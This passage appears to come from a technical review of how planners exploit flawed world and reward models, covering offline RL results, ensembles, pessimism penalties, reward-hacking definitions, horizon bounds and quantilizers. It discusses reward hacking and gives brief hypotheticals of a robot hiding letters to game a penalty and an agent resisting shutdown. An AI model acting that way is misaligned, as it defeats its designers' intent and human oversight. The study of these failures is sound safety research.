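Rigter and colleagues compared these methods on D4RL, a standard set of recordings for offline learning. Scores on each dataset are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table shows total scores over 12 datasets of simulated running and hopping robots and 6 of a robot navigating a maze. CQL is a pessimistic method that uses no world model.

| Method | Robots (12 datasets) | Mazes (6 datasets) |
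|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 826 | 67 |
| MOReL | 773 | 0 |
| CQL | 767 | 304 |
| RAMBO without the adversarial training | 694 | 46 |
| MOPO | 413 | 0 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 301 | 120 |

Adversarial training added 132 points on the robots. But RAMBO scored 281 points more than MOPO even without it, so other differences between the programs matter more than the pessimism. The comparison also favors RAMBO somewhat, because Rigter and colleagues ran three settings per dataset and reported the one that did best in the real environment. When they chose the setting from the offline training alone, RAMBO's total was 785. One of the three settings turned off the adversarial term, and it was the best on some datasets.

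Pessimism may not be enough in mazes, where MOPO and MOReL both scored zero, less than simply copying the behavior in the data. Rigter and colleagues suggest that agents with world models may be too aggressive and run into walls, which is the sort of error that pessimism is supposed to prevent.

### Pessimism in a planner

These offline methods train a policy on short rollouts and don't search before each action. Evers (2026) tested similar remedies in a planner from TD-MPC2's family in *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The agent has two value networks and four dynamics heads, which are small networks that each predict the next latent state from a shared encoding. Each pairing of a dynamics head with a value network gives one estimate of a plan's return, so there are eight estimates.

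To test whether the planner exploits a single model, Evers planned with partly trained agents on four tasks, starting from 512 recorded states. One planner maximized the estimate from a single pair, and the other maximized the average of all eight. Evers then ran the plans for three steps in the real simulator. Plans optimized against a single pair scored very highly on that pair but much lower in the simulator, where they were often worse than the action the policy would have taken without search. Plans optimized against the average had lower predicted returns but did better than the policy in the simulator.

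This is direct evidence that a planner exploits the errors of one model and that averaging reduces the damage. It doesn't cover errors shared by the agent's two value networks, though. These networks estimated the rest of the return after the three simulated steps, so an error they shared would have counted as real reward.

The gain grows with the number of heads. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of this work, found that using two, four and eight heads raised the area under the learning curve by 10%, 22% and 33% on five tasks. The full agent, which also averages over planning depths, needed 57% fewer environment steps to match its predecessor's final performance. Its reward and value networks learn to predict correctly from every head's imagined states, so they compensate for several models' mistakes, much as Talvitie's reward model did for a single model's.

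Pessimism gave more mixed results. The agent uses it only when it replans from old states to produce fresh training targets for its policy. It then maximizes

$$\hat Q - \beta\,\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat Q$ is the average of the eight estimates and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard error of that average. At the chosen $\beta$ of 10, this subtracts about 3.5 standard deviations of the estimates. On a task in which a humanoid with hands has to walk, that value worked best and 30 was worse, though still better than no penalty. On a running dog, larger penalties lowered the score. Tasks that end early when something goes wrong tended to benefit and others didn't, perhaps because an overrated action that makes the robot fall costs it all the later reward.

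Also applying the penalty when the agent acts brought no further improvement. Evers argues that an agent should exploit its models' errors when it acts, because the results go into the data and correct the errors. It shouldn't do so when it produces training targets, because it never carries out those plans and the errors go into the policy uncorrected. This is the same correction argument, and it holds only where falling over does little harm. A kitchen robot would need pessimism most when it acts, which is where these experiments found no benefit from it.

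### When disagreement is the wrong signal

An agent can be confident in its prediction and still be in danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detected with 32 laser beams. The planner compared 50 ten-step action sequences and added a risk term with weight $\lambda$ to the cost. When the risk term was the disagreement among world models, the robot collided in 30% of episodes at $\lambda=1$ and 34% at $\lambda=5$, compared with 26% without the term.

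The increase was 16 more collisions in 200 episodes, so part of it could be chance, but the penalty didn't make the robot safer. Wang explains that disagreement was high where the sensors gave ambiguous readings or the data was sparse, and that it had little to do with how close the obstacles were (the correlation was about 0.1). Avoiding unpredictable places sometimes pushed the robot into predictable corridors near the hazards.

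Signals tied to the outcome worked much better at $\lambda=5$ with the same world model and planner. A small network trained on past collisions reduced the collision rate to 14%, an estimate of the time to impact reduced it to 11%, and the shortest predicted distance to an obstacle reduced it to 1%. A very cautious robot can avoid collisions by not moving, and Wang warns that too heavy a penalty keeps the robot from its goal. The result applies to settings where the agent can't see everything and a small change in position can mean a crash. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better with full information and smooth motion.

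Some planners reward disagreement among predictions instead of penalizing it. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) describes one that samples several futures for each plan and treats the variance among them as a reason to explore, because an agent that can't see everything has to look around to learn more. Whether a planner should seek or avoid disagreement therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which can't be determined from the models' predictions.

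### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models using Gao and colleagues' setup with a gold reward model. In some runs, they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons. Optimizing the lowest score in the ensemble, or penalizing disagreement, practically eliminated over-optimization in best-of-$n$ sampling. In reinforcement learning, these methods reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

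*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) is less encouraging. Its ensembles also did better than single reward models, and did best when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than just separate fine-tuning runs. But some kinds of exploitation persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

The two results are consistent, because ensembles remove the exploits their members disagree on, and a search that continues long enough will be left with the exploits they share. The gold reward model may also hide some of the shared errors, since it is a network too. If it overrates an answer for the same reason as the smaller models, that answer counts as good in the experiment. Bukharin and colleagues' attack can't find such errors either, since it relied on two reward models disagreeing. An ensemble containing both would flag most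 of the answers the attack found.

A planner that refines its plans over many rounds is a harder test than best-of-$n$ because it has far more chances to find a plan that every reward model overrates.

### Novelty, priors and the cost of caution

Some alignment researchers think that a penalty on unfamiliar outcomes would give the agent a new and unwanted goal. Suppose the household robot predicts that its family is about to move. Helping them pack has an average score of 10, but the new flat is not in the models' training data, and their scores have a standard deviation of 4. Hiding the landlord's letters keeps everything as it is, and every model scores it 7. A penalty of one standard deviation lowers the score for helping to 6, which makes hiding the letters the better plan. Space colonization would also be unlike anything in the training data, so a powerful agent with such a penalty would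 have a reason to prevent it.

This objection is stronger against novelty detectors than against error estimates. Yu and colleagues designed their penalty to grow with the model's estimated error rather than with distance from the data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that such penalties identify errors in predicted dynamics well but identify unfamiliar data less accurately, and that the error doesn't necessarily grow as an agent moves away from the data. A robot whose models generalize well to new flats would face little penalty for helping there. The objection still applies wherever the models don't generalize, which is also where the penalty is needed.

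Another worry is that the planner will exploit the detector too, since maximizing reward minus a penalty favors plans that the reward model overrates and the detector misses. The researchers who raise this worry concede that the detector has an easier job, because it only has to recognize that an outcome is strange, which people do fairly well, and doesn't have to judge how good the outcome is. But novelty scores mostly failed to flag the adversarial plans on Wall and Cube. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a helper model is more likely to be exploited if it directly supplies the signal that the main system optimizes. By that reasoning, a detector that only alerts a person is safer than one whose output goes into the plan's score, at least until the agent can predict what triggers the alert and avoid it.

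A more principled approach is Bayesian. The agent assigns a probability to each reward function that people might have meant and avoids plans that do badly under any plausible one. Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot without thinking of lava, because her test area has none. Her reward is equally consistent with wanting the robot to avoid lava and with not caring, so a cautious robot goes around it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies similar reasoning to a guard that would check an agent's actions as it runs. It derives bounds on the probability of harm under the true hypothesis about the world, which is unknown.

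Critics reply that this solution assumes a sound prior. If the agent assigns zero probability to the right reward function, no evidence can raise it. If all the candidates are versions of one learned network, they may share a flaw that makes a plan like C look good under all of them. Maximizing the average reward across candidates keeps any bias they share, while maximizing the lowest reward again penalizes whatever is unfamiliar. A set of candidates broad enough to guarantee that it includes the right reward function would probably also include some under which every plan is unacceptable, leaving the agent unable to act.

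The researchers who raised the worries about novelty also consider alternatives to a penalty. One is to rely on more capable reward models, but a model that judges every possible plan correctly might need goals and plans of its own, which could make it dangerous too. Another is to train directly on the expensive human signal, which leaves no reward model to exploit but requires a human judgement each time the agent needs a reward.

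Caution can also make a planner reject the better plan. Plan B might really be worth 11, in which case the planner lost 3 by choosing A. MOPO's developers wanted their agent to go beyond its recordings, since the recorded behaviour is usually mediocre, and a large enough penalty would prevent that. In the extreme, developers could allow only a few plans they had approved in advance, which would be safe but not very useful.

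An uncertain agent can also ask the user about a plan instead of rejecting it. ReQueST used disagreement among its reward models to choose some of the imagined trajectories it showed to the user, so it would ask about an uncertain plan like B. Disagreement would never lead it to ask about plan C, but it also showed the user the trajectories with the highest predicted reward, and those would include a plan like C.

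## Whether limits on search are enough

A developer can also leave the models as they are and restrict the planner to shorter plans, fewer candidates, or plans that a trusted source would have proposed. Another limit, stopping the search early, recovered part of what longer search had lost on the Wall task. How much protection such limits can give depends partly on whether an imperfect world model can ever be safe to plan with.

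### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a strict definition of safety. Let $J$ be a policy's real return and $\hat J$ the return that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that it ranks the wrong way round:

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

Whether a model is exploitable depends only on how it ranks policies. Even a very accurate model is exploitable if its small errors reverse the order of two policies. Overrating every policy by the same amount doesn't make a model exploitable, because the ranking stays the same.

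The definition adapts one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room at 1. A reward function that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking. A reward function that counts only the attic does reverse it, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In this example, leaving rooms out is safe only if together they are worth no more than any single room that was kept.

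This robot has only eight possible plans, and the safe cases disappear when the set of policies is large. Suppose the robot may also choose its policy by lottery before it starts, and the world model is right about which policy is best and which is worst. Every other policy is worth as much as some lottery between those two. If a policy is really worth a lottery with a 40% chance of the best policy, but the model values it at a 60% chance, then a 50% lottery is better than the policy in reality and worse in the model. The model can avoid such reversals only by ranking every policy correctly, including the lotteries.

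Most agents choose each action with some probability that depends on the state, rather than holding a lottery at the start. For these agents, the proof treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities, and compares the slopes of the real and predicted returns there. If some small change to those probabilities raises the real return and lowers the predicted one, the policies just before and just after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, either the two returns always rise and fall together, so the model ranks every policy correctly, or the model predicts the same return for every policy. Every other model has a reversed pair in any set of policies that includes every point in some small region.

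Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take one particular action in each state, doesn't help, since each of these sets also fills a small region. Skalse and colleagues proved this for reward functions, but their proof relied on the return being linear in the rewards. The return isn't linear in the world model's probabilities, so the newer paper uses a different argument, which covers both cases.

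Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of policies, there is an imperfect reward function that never reverses the true order of two policies. (The newer paper adds a minor condition that their proof had overlooked.) World models have no equivalent guarantee, but the counterexample is fairly harmless. It has three policies, of which one earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one falls in between under any world model. Every world model therefore ranks them correctly, so there is no imperfect ranking to find. The bigger practical problem is that even the guarantee for rewards only establishes that a suitable reward function exists. A planner choosing among 10,000 candidates has a finite list, but nothing ensures that its learned networks rank that list correctly.

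A planner will not necessarily exploit an exploitable model. A reversed ranking of two policies has no effect if the search never considers them. Some reversals are harmless in any case. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for washing dishes undervalues solving climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes was very unlikely to solve it anyway. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and say that limiting the set of policies or limiting optimization could prevent hacking.

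A looser definition of hackability fits the practical worry better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses one from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than a reference policy. Bakshi and Bose's hard search on Half-cheetah failed in much this way, doing worse than the copied policy it started from.

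### How far ahead a flawed model can be trusted

The simulation lemma, a classic result in reinforcement learning, bounds the gap between a policy's predicted and real returns. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\varepsilon_r$ be the largest reward error, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation error, meaning the share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states. Then

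$$|J-\hat J| \le \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose the rewards are exact and $\delta$ is 1%. At a discount factor of 0.99, the return can be at most 100, and the bound is $0.99\times0.01/0.0001=99$, so a policy with a predicted return of 99 could be worth nothing. A discount factor of 0.9 shortens the horizon to a tenth. The return can then be at most 10 and the bound is 0.9, which reduces the possible error from 99% of the maximum return to 9%.

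The classic bound exaggerates the danger, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed. It adds a fresh 1% error at every step, even for rollouts that have already gone wrong, and over a long horizon these errors add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. Their bound is

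$$|J-\hat J| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

which gives 49.7 out of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.83 out of 10 at 0.9.

This bound can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, suppose a state pays 1 at every step but has a 1% chance per step of leading to a state that pays nothing forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a world model that leaves out this chance predicts a return of 100, while the real return is 50.3. World models can easily miss rare, irreversible accidents like this. Lobel and Parr also note that an agent that picks its policy by planning in the model can lose up to twice the bound. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 1.7 out of a maximum return of 10, but at 0.99 it is 99.5 out of 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

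The same bound produces a positive result if designers tolerate small reversals. Suppose a reversal counts only when reality prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. For that to happen, the model must be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ about at least one of the two. Setting Lobel and Parr's bound equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the longest safe horizon:

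$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\le H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With an error of 1% and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. At a horizon of 100 steps, a tolerance of 10 is about the same fraction of the maximum return, and it requires the error to be below about 0.11%. Planning nine times as far ahead therefore requires a world model with about one-ninth the error.

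Actual reversals can be much smaller than the theory allows. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a three-state example with $\delta=0.81$ and a maximum return of 10 had no reversal larger than 0.66, while the theory allowed up to 8.79. Another, with $\delta=0.64$, had reversals of up to 4.35, while the theory allowed up to 8.52.

In practice, the harder problem is determining $\delta$, because it is the largest error over all states and actions, and test data usually give only an average. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error on recorded data, but this version adds a penalty for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. A planner that searches widely makes that penalty larger.

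A shorter horizon also helps less with errors in the reward model than with errors in the world model. A 1% reward error can change the return by 1 out of 100 at the long horizon and by 0.1 out of 10 at the short one, which is 1% either way. If a human-trained reward model badly overrates a state that the agent can reach in one step, the agent can still choose that state when planning only one step ahead.

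### Planning less far ahead

An agent that plans less far ahead can do worse because it ignores later rewards. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that plan with a lower discount factor than the one that defines their task. Its bound on the loss has one term for the ignored rewards and another for errors in the model. If the task's discount factor is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9, the first term alone can be as large as 90% of the maximum possible return. The second term shrinks as the agent collects more data, so the best planning horizon grows with experience.

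They explain the benefit of short horizons as protection against overfitting. With the reward function fixed, an agent that cares only about the next reward has, barring ties, the same optimal policy under every possible world model. As the discount factor approaches 1, the number of policies that are optimal under some world model grows. With 10 states and 2 actions, it rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. When fewer policies could be optimal, there are fewer chances for a model error to make a worse policy look best, much as in the optimizer's curse.

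Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size, with world models estimated from 5 to 50 short recordings each. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well below the true 0.99, and it rose with more data. They found the same pattern with a tree search that used an accurate simulator, where the errors came from sampling too few futures. An intermediate depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) also supports shorter horizons, especially when the agent can't observe everything.

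Agents that train in imagination can use short rollouts even when the task is long. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which starts many short rollouts from real recorded states, so the world model never has to predict a whole 1,000-step episode. After 300,000 real steps, MBPO controlled a simulated four-legged robot as well as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million.

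On a hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still accurate enough for rollouts of that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also found that predicted and real returns were highly correlated on the hopping robot. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates.

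The theory behind MBPO is less reassuring than the results. Its worst-case bound, taken literally, implies that the best rollout length is zero. The researchers could justify using the model only after they measured how well it generalized to new policies and found that, with more training data, its error grew more slowly as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data.

A fixed limit is the same in every state, even though a model may be reliable in an open room and poor near a doorway. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a planner that learns how quickly errors build up around each state and chooses its horizon accordingly, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes a way to adapt the length of MBPO's rollouts. Such methods make more use of the model where it is reliable, but they have to estimate where it is wrong, so they can miss errors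 for the same reasons that uncertainty penalties do.

A short horizon can also leave dangers out of a plan, as it did for Bakshi and Bose's hopping robot, whose plans were too short to include its falls.

### What the value function brings back

Planners such as TD-MPC2's add a value function at the end of the plan to make up for a short horizon. *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Feinberg, Wan and colleagues, 2018) analysed this combination and used it to train a value function. With a perfect world model, the error remaining after $H$ steps would be the value function's error multiplied by $\gamma^H$.

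At a discount factor of 0.99, planning three steps ahead leaves 97% of the value function's error, and planning ten steps ahead leaves 90%. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first three steps can contribute at most about 3 points, while the value function can contribute up to 97. A three-step planner therefore avoids most world-model error but relies almost entirely on the value function. Lin and colleagues measured TD-MPC2's value estimates for the humanoid and found them many times too high.

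The value function may also be less accurate at the states where plans end than at the states it learned from. Feinberg and colleagues found that this mismatch could cancel the benefit of looking ahead even with a perfect world model. They then trained the value function on imagined states too, which greatly improved performance. This fix assumes that the imagined states are accurate and the reward function is known, so it helps less when the reward comes from human judgements.

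Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much depth matters for MuZero on eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban and two Atari games. On a scale where random play is 0% and the full agent 100%, an agent that searched only during training reached a median of 90%. Limiting the tree to two steps during training still gave reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban. Trained agents that then received 625 simulations per move, instead of the usual 10 to 50, scored a median of 4.7 percentage points lower. (Go was not part of that last test.)

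So limiting search hurts performance little on many standard tasks. But search at decision time made a large difference in Go and in swinging up a two-link pendulum, and Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments don't require much reasoning. Limits on search probably hurt performance most on the tasks where people would most want a planner.

Hamrick and colleagues also tried replacing MuZero's guided tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn without consulting the prior policy. Performance collapsed, even when the true simulator replaced the world model. In Sokoban, a five-step search tried each of the five available moves once and took the one with the highest value, yet it did much worse than the prior policy alone. They conclude that the value function is less accurate for actions the prior seldom chooses. Even this small search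 did damage, because the planner chose among actions that the prior would have excluded. This suggests limiting which plans the planner may choose, as well as how many it compares.

### Quantilizers

Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers as a possible alternative to maximizing a reward. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with maximizing by describing an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

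A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution $D$ over plans, such as the plans a careful person might choose. It ranks them by predicted score and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ (the top 1% if $q=0.01$), in proportion to their probability under $D$. At $q=1$ it imitates the trusted source, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches an ordinary maximizer.

Its safety guarantee takes one line to prove. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ of the probability makes each remaining plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)\ge0$ is the harm that plan $a$ would do, then

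$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[c(a)]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a),$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. If a plan from the trusted source causes a catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes one at most one time in ten thousand.

The quantilizer's bound holds even if every harmful plan gets a top score, and it doesn't require knowing which plans are harmful or where the reward model is wrong. Pessimism has no such guarantee when all the models share an error. A limit on KL divergence is weaker too, because with heavy-tailed errors a very rare overrated answer can become a million times as likely with almost no increase in KL divergence. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could make that answer at most 100 times as likely.

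Some ordinary methods have the same property. Best-of-100 sampling makes any plan at most 100 times as likely, because the plan must be among the 100 samples to win. One round of the idealized cross-entropy planner is a quantilizer with $q=0.1$, but the factors multiply across rounds. After ten rounds, a plan can be ten billion times as likely as at the start, so the bound no longer limits the probability of a harm that began at one in a million. TD-MPC2's six rounds, idealized in the same way, allow a factor of about 260,000.

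Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If an agent picks from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become about a million times as likely. A developer would have to apply the limit to the whole plan or divide a fixed allowance among the steps. Risk also accumulates over many plans. If each of 10,000 independent plans has a one in ten thousand risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%, compared with about 1% for the trusted source.

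### Finding a distribution to trust

If the trusted source is already competent, a quantilizer gives up little performance. Suppose the source's plans have accurate, normally distributed scores. The average plan in the top 1% then scores 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 plans scores 3.24 on average. Choosing the best of 1,000 would therefore gain 0.57 standard deviations but raise the limit on harm tenfold.

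Such a source is hard to find. PlaNet starts from random joint movements, but even the best 1% of those won't carry a tray of cups. Recorded human behaviour is a better candidate. Dreamer 4's frozen copy of its human players and Bakshi and Bose's copied robot policy are small examples. But a network trained to copy people can go wrong in situations that nobody recorded, and people sometimes do serious harm.

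It's also hard to verify that the distribution is safe enough. To be 95% confident that catastrophes happen no more than once in a million plans, developers would need about three million trials without a catastrophe. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could cause a catastrophe up to one time in ten.

Critics also argue that maximization isn't the real source of danger. An agent that wants only a fixed number of paperclips might still try to stop people from switching it off, because being switched off would put even that modest target at risk. A quantilizer avoids such plans only to the extent that they are rare in its trusted distribution. How rare they are may depend on the task, because a distribution that produces good plans for ambitious tasks might also produce more plans of this kind.

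The guarantee also rules out most of what makes planners powerful. If a brilliant plan has a one-in-a-billion chance under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ will choose it with a probability of at most one in ten million. A quantilizer could use each round of choices to improve the prior for the next, as MuZero does. But with $q=0.01$, a plan could be a million times as likely after three rounds as it was under the trusted distribution, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe could become a certainty.
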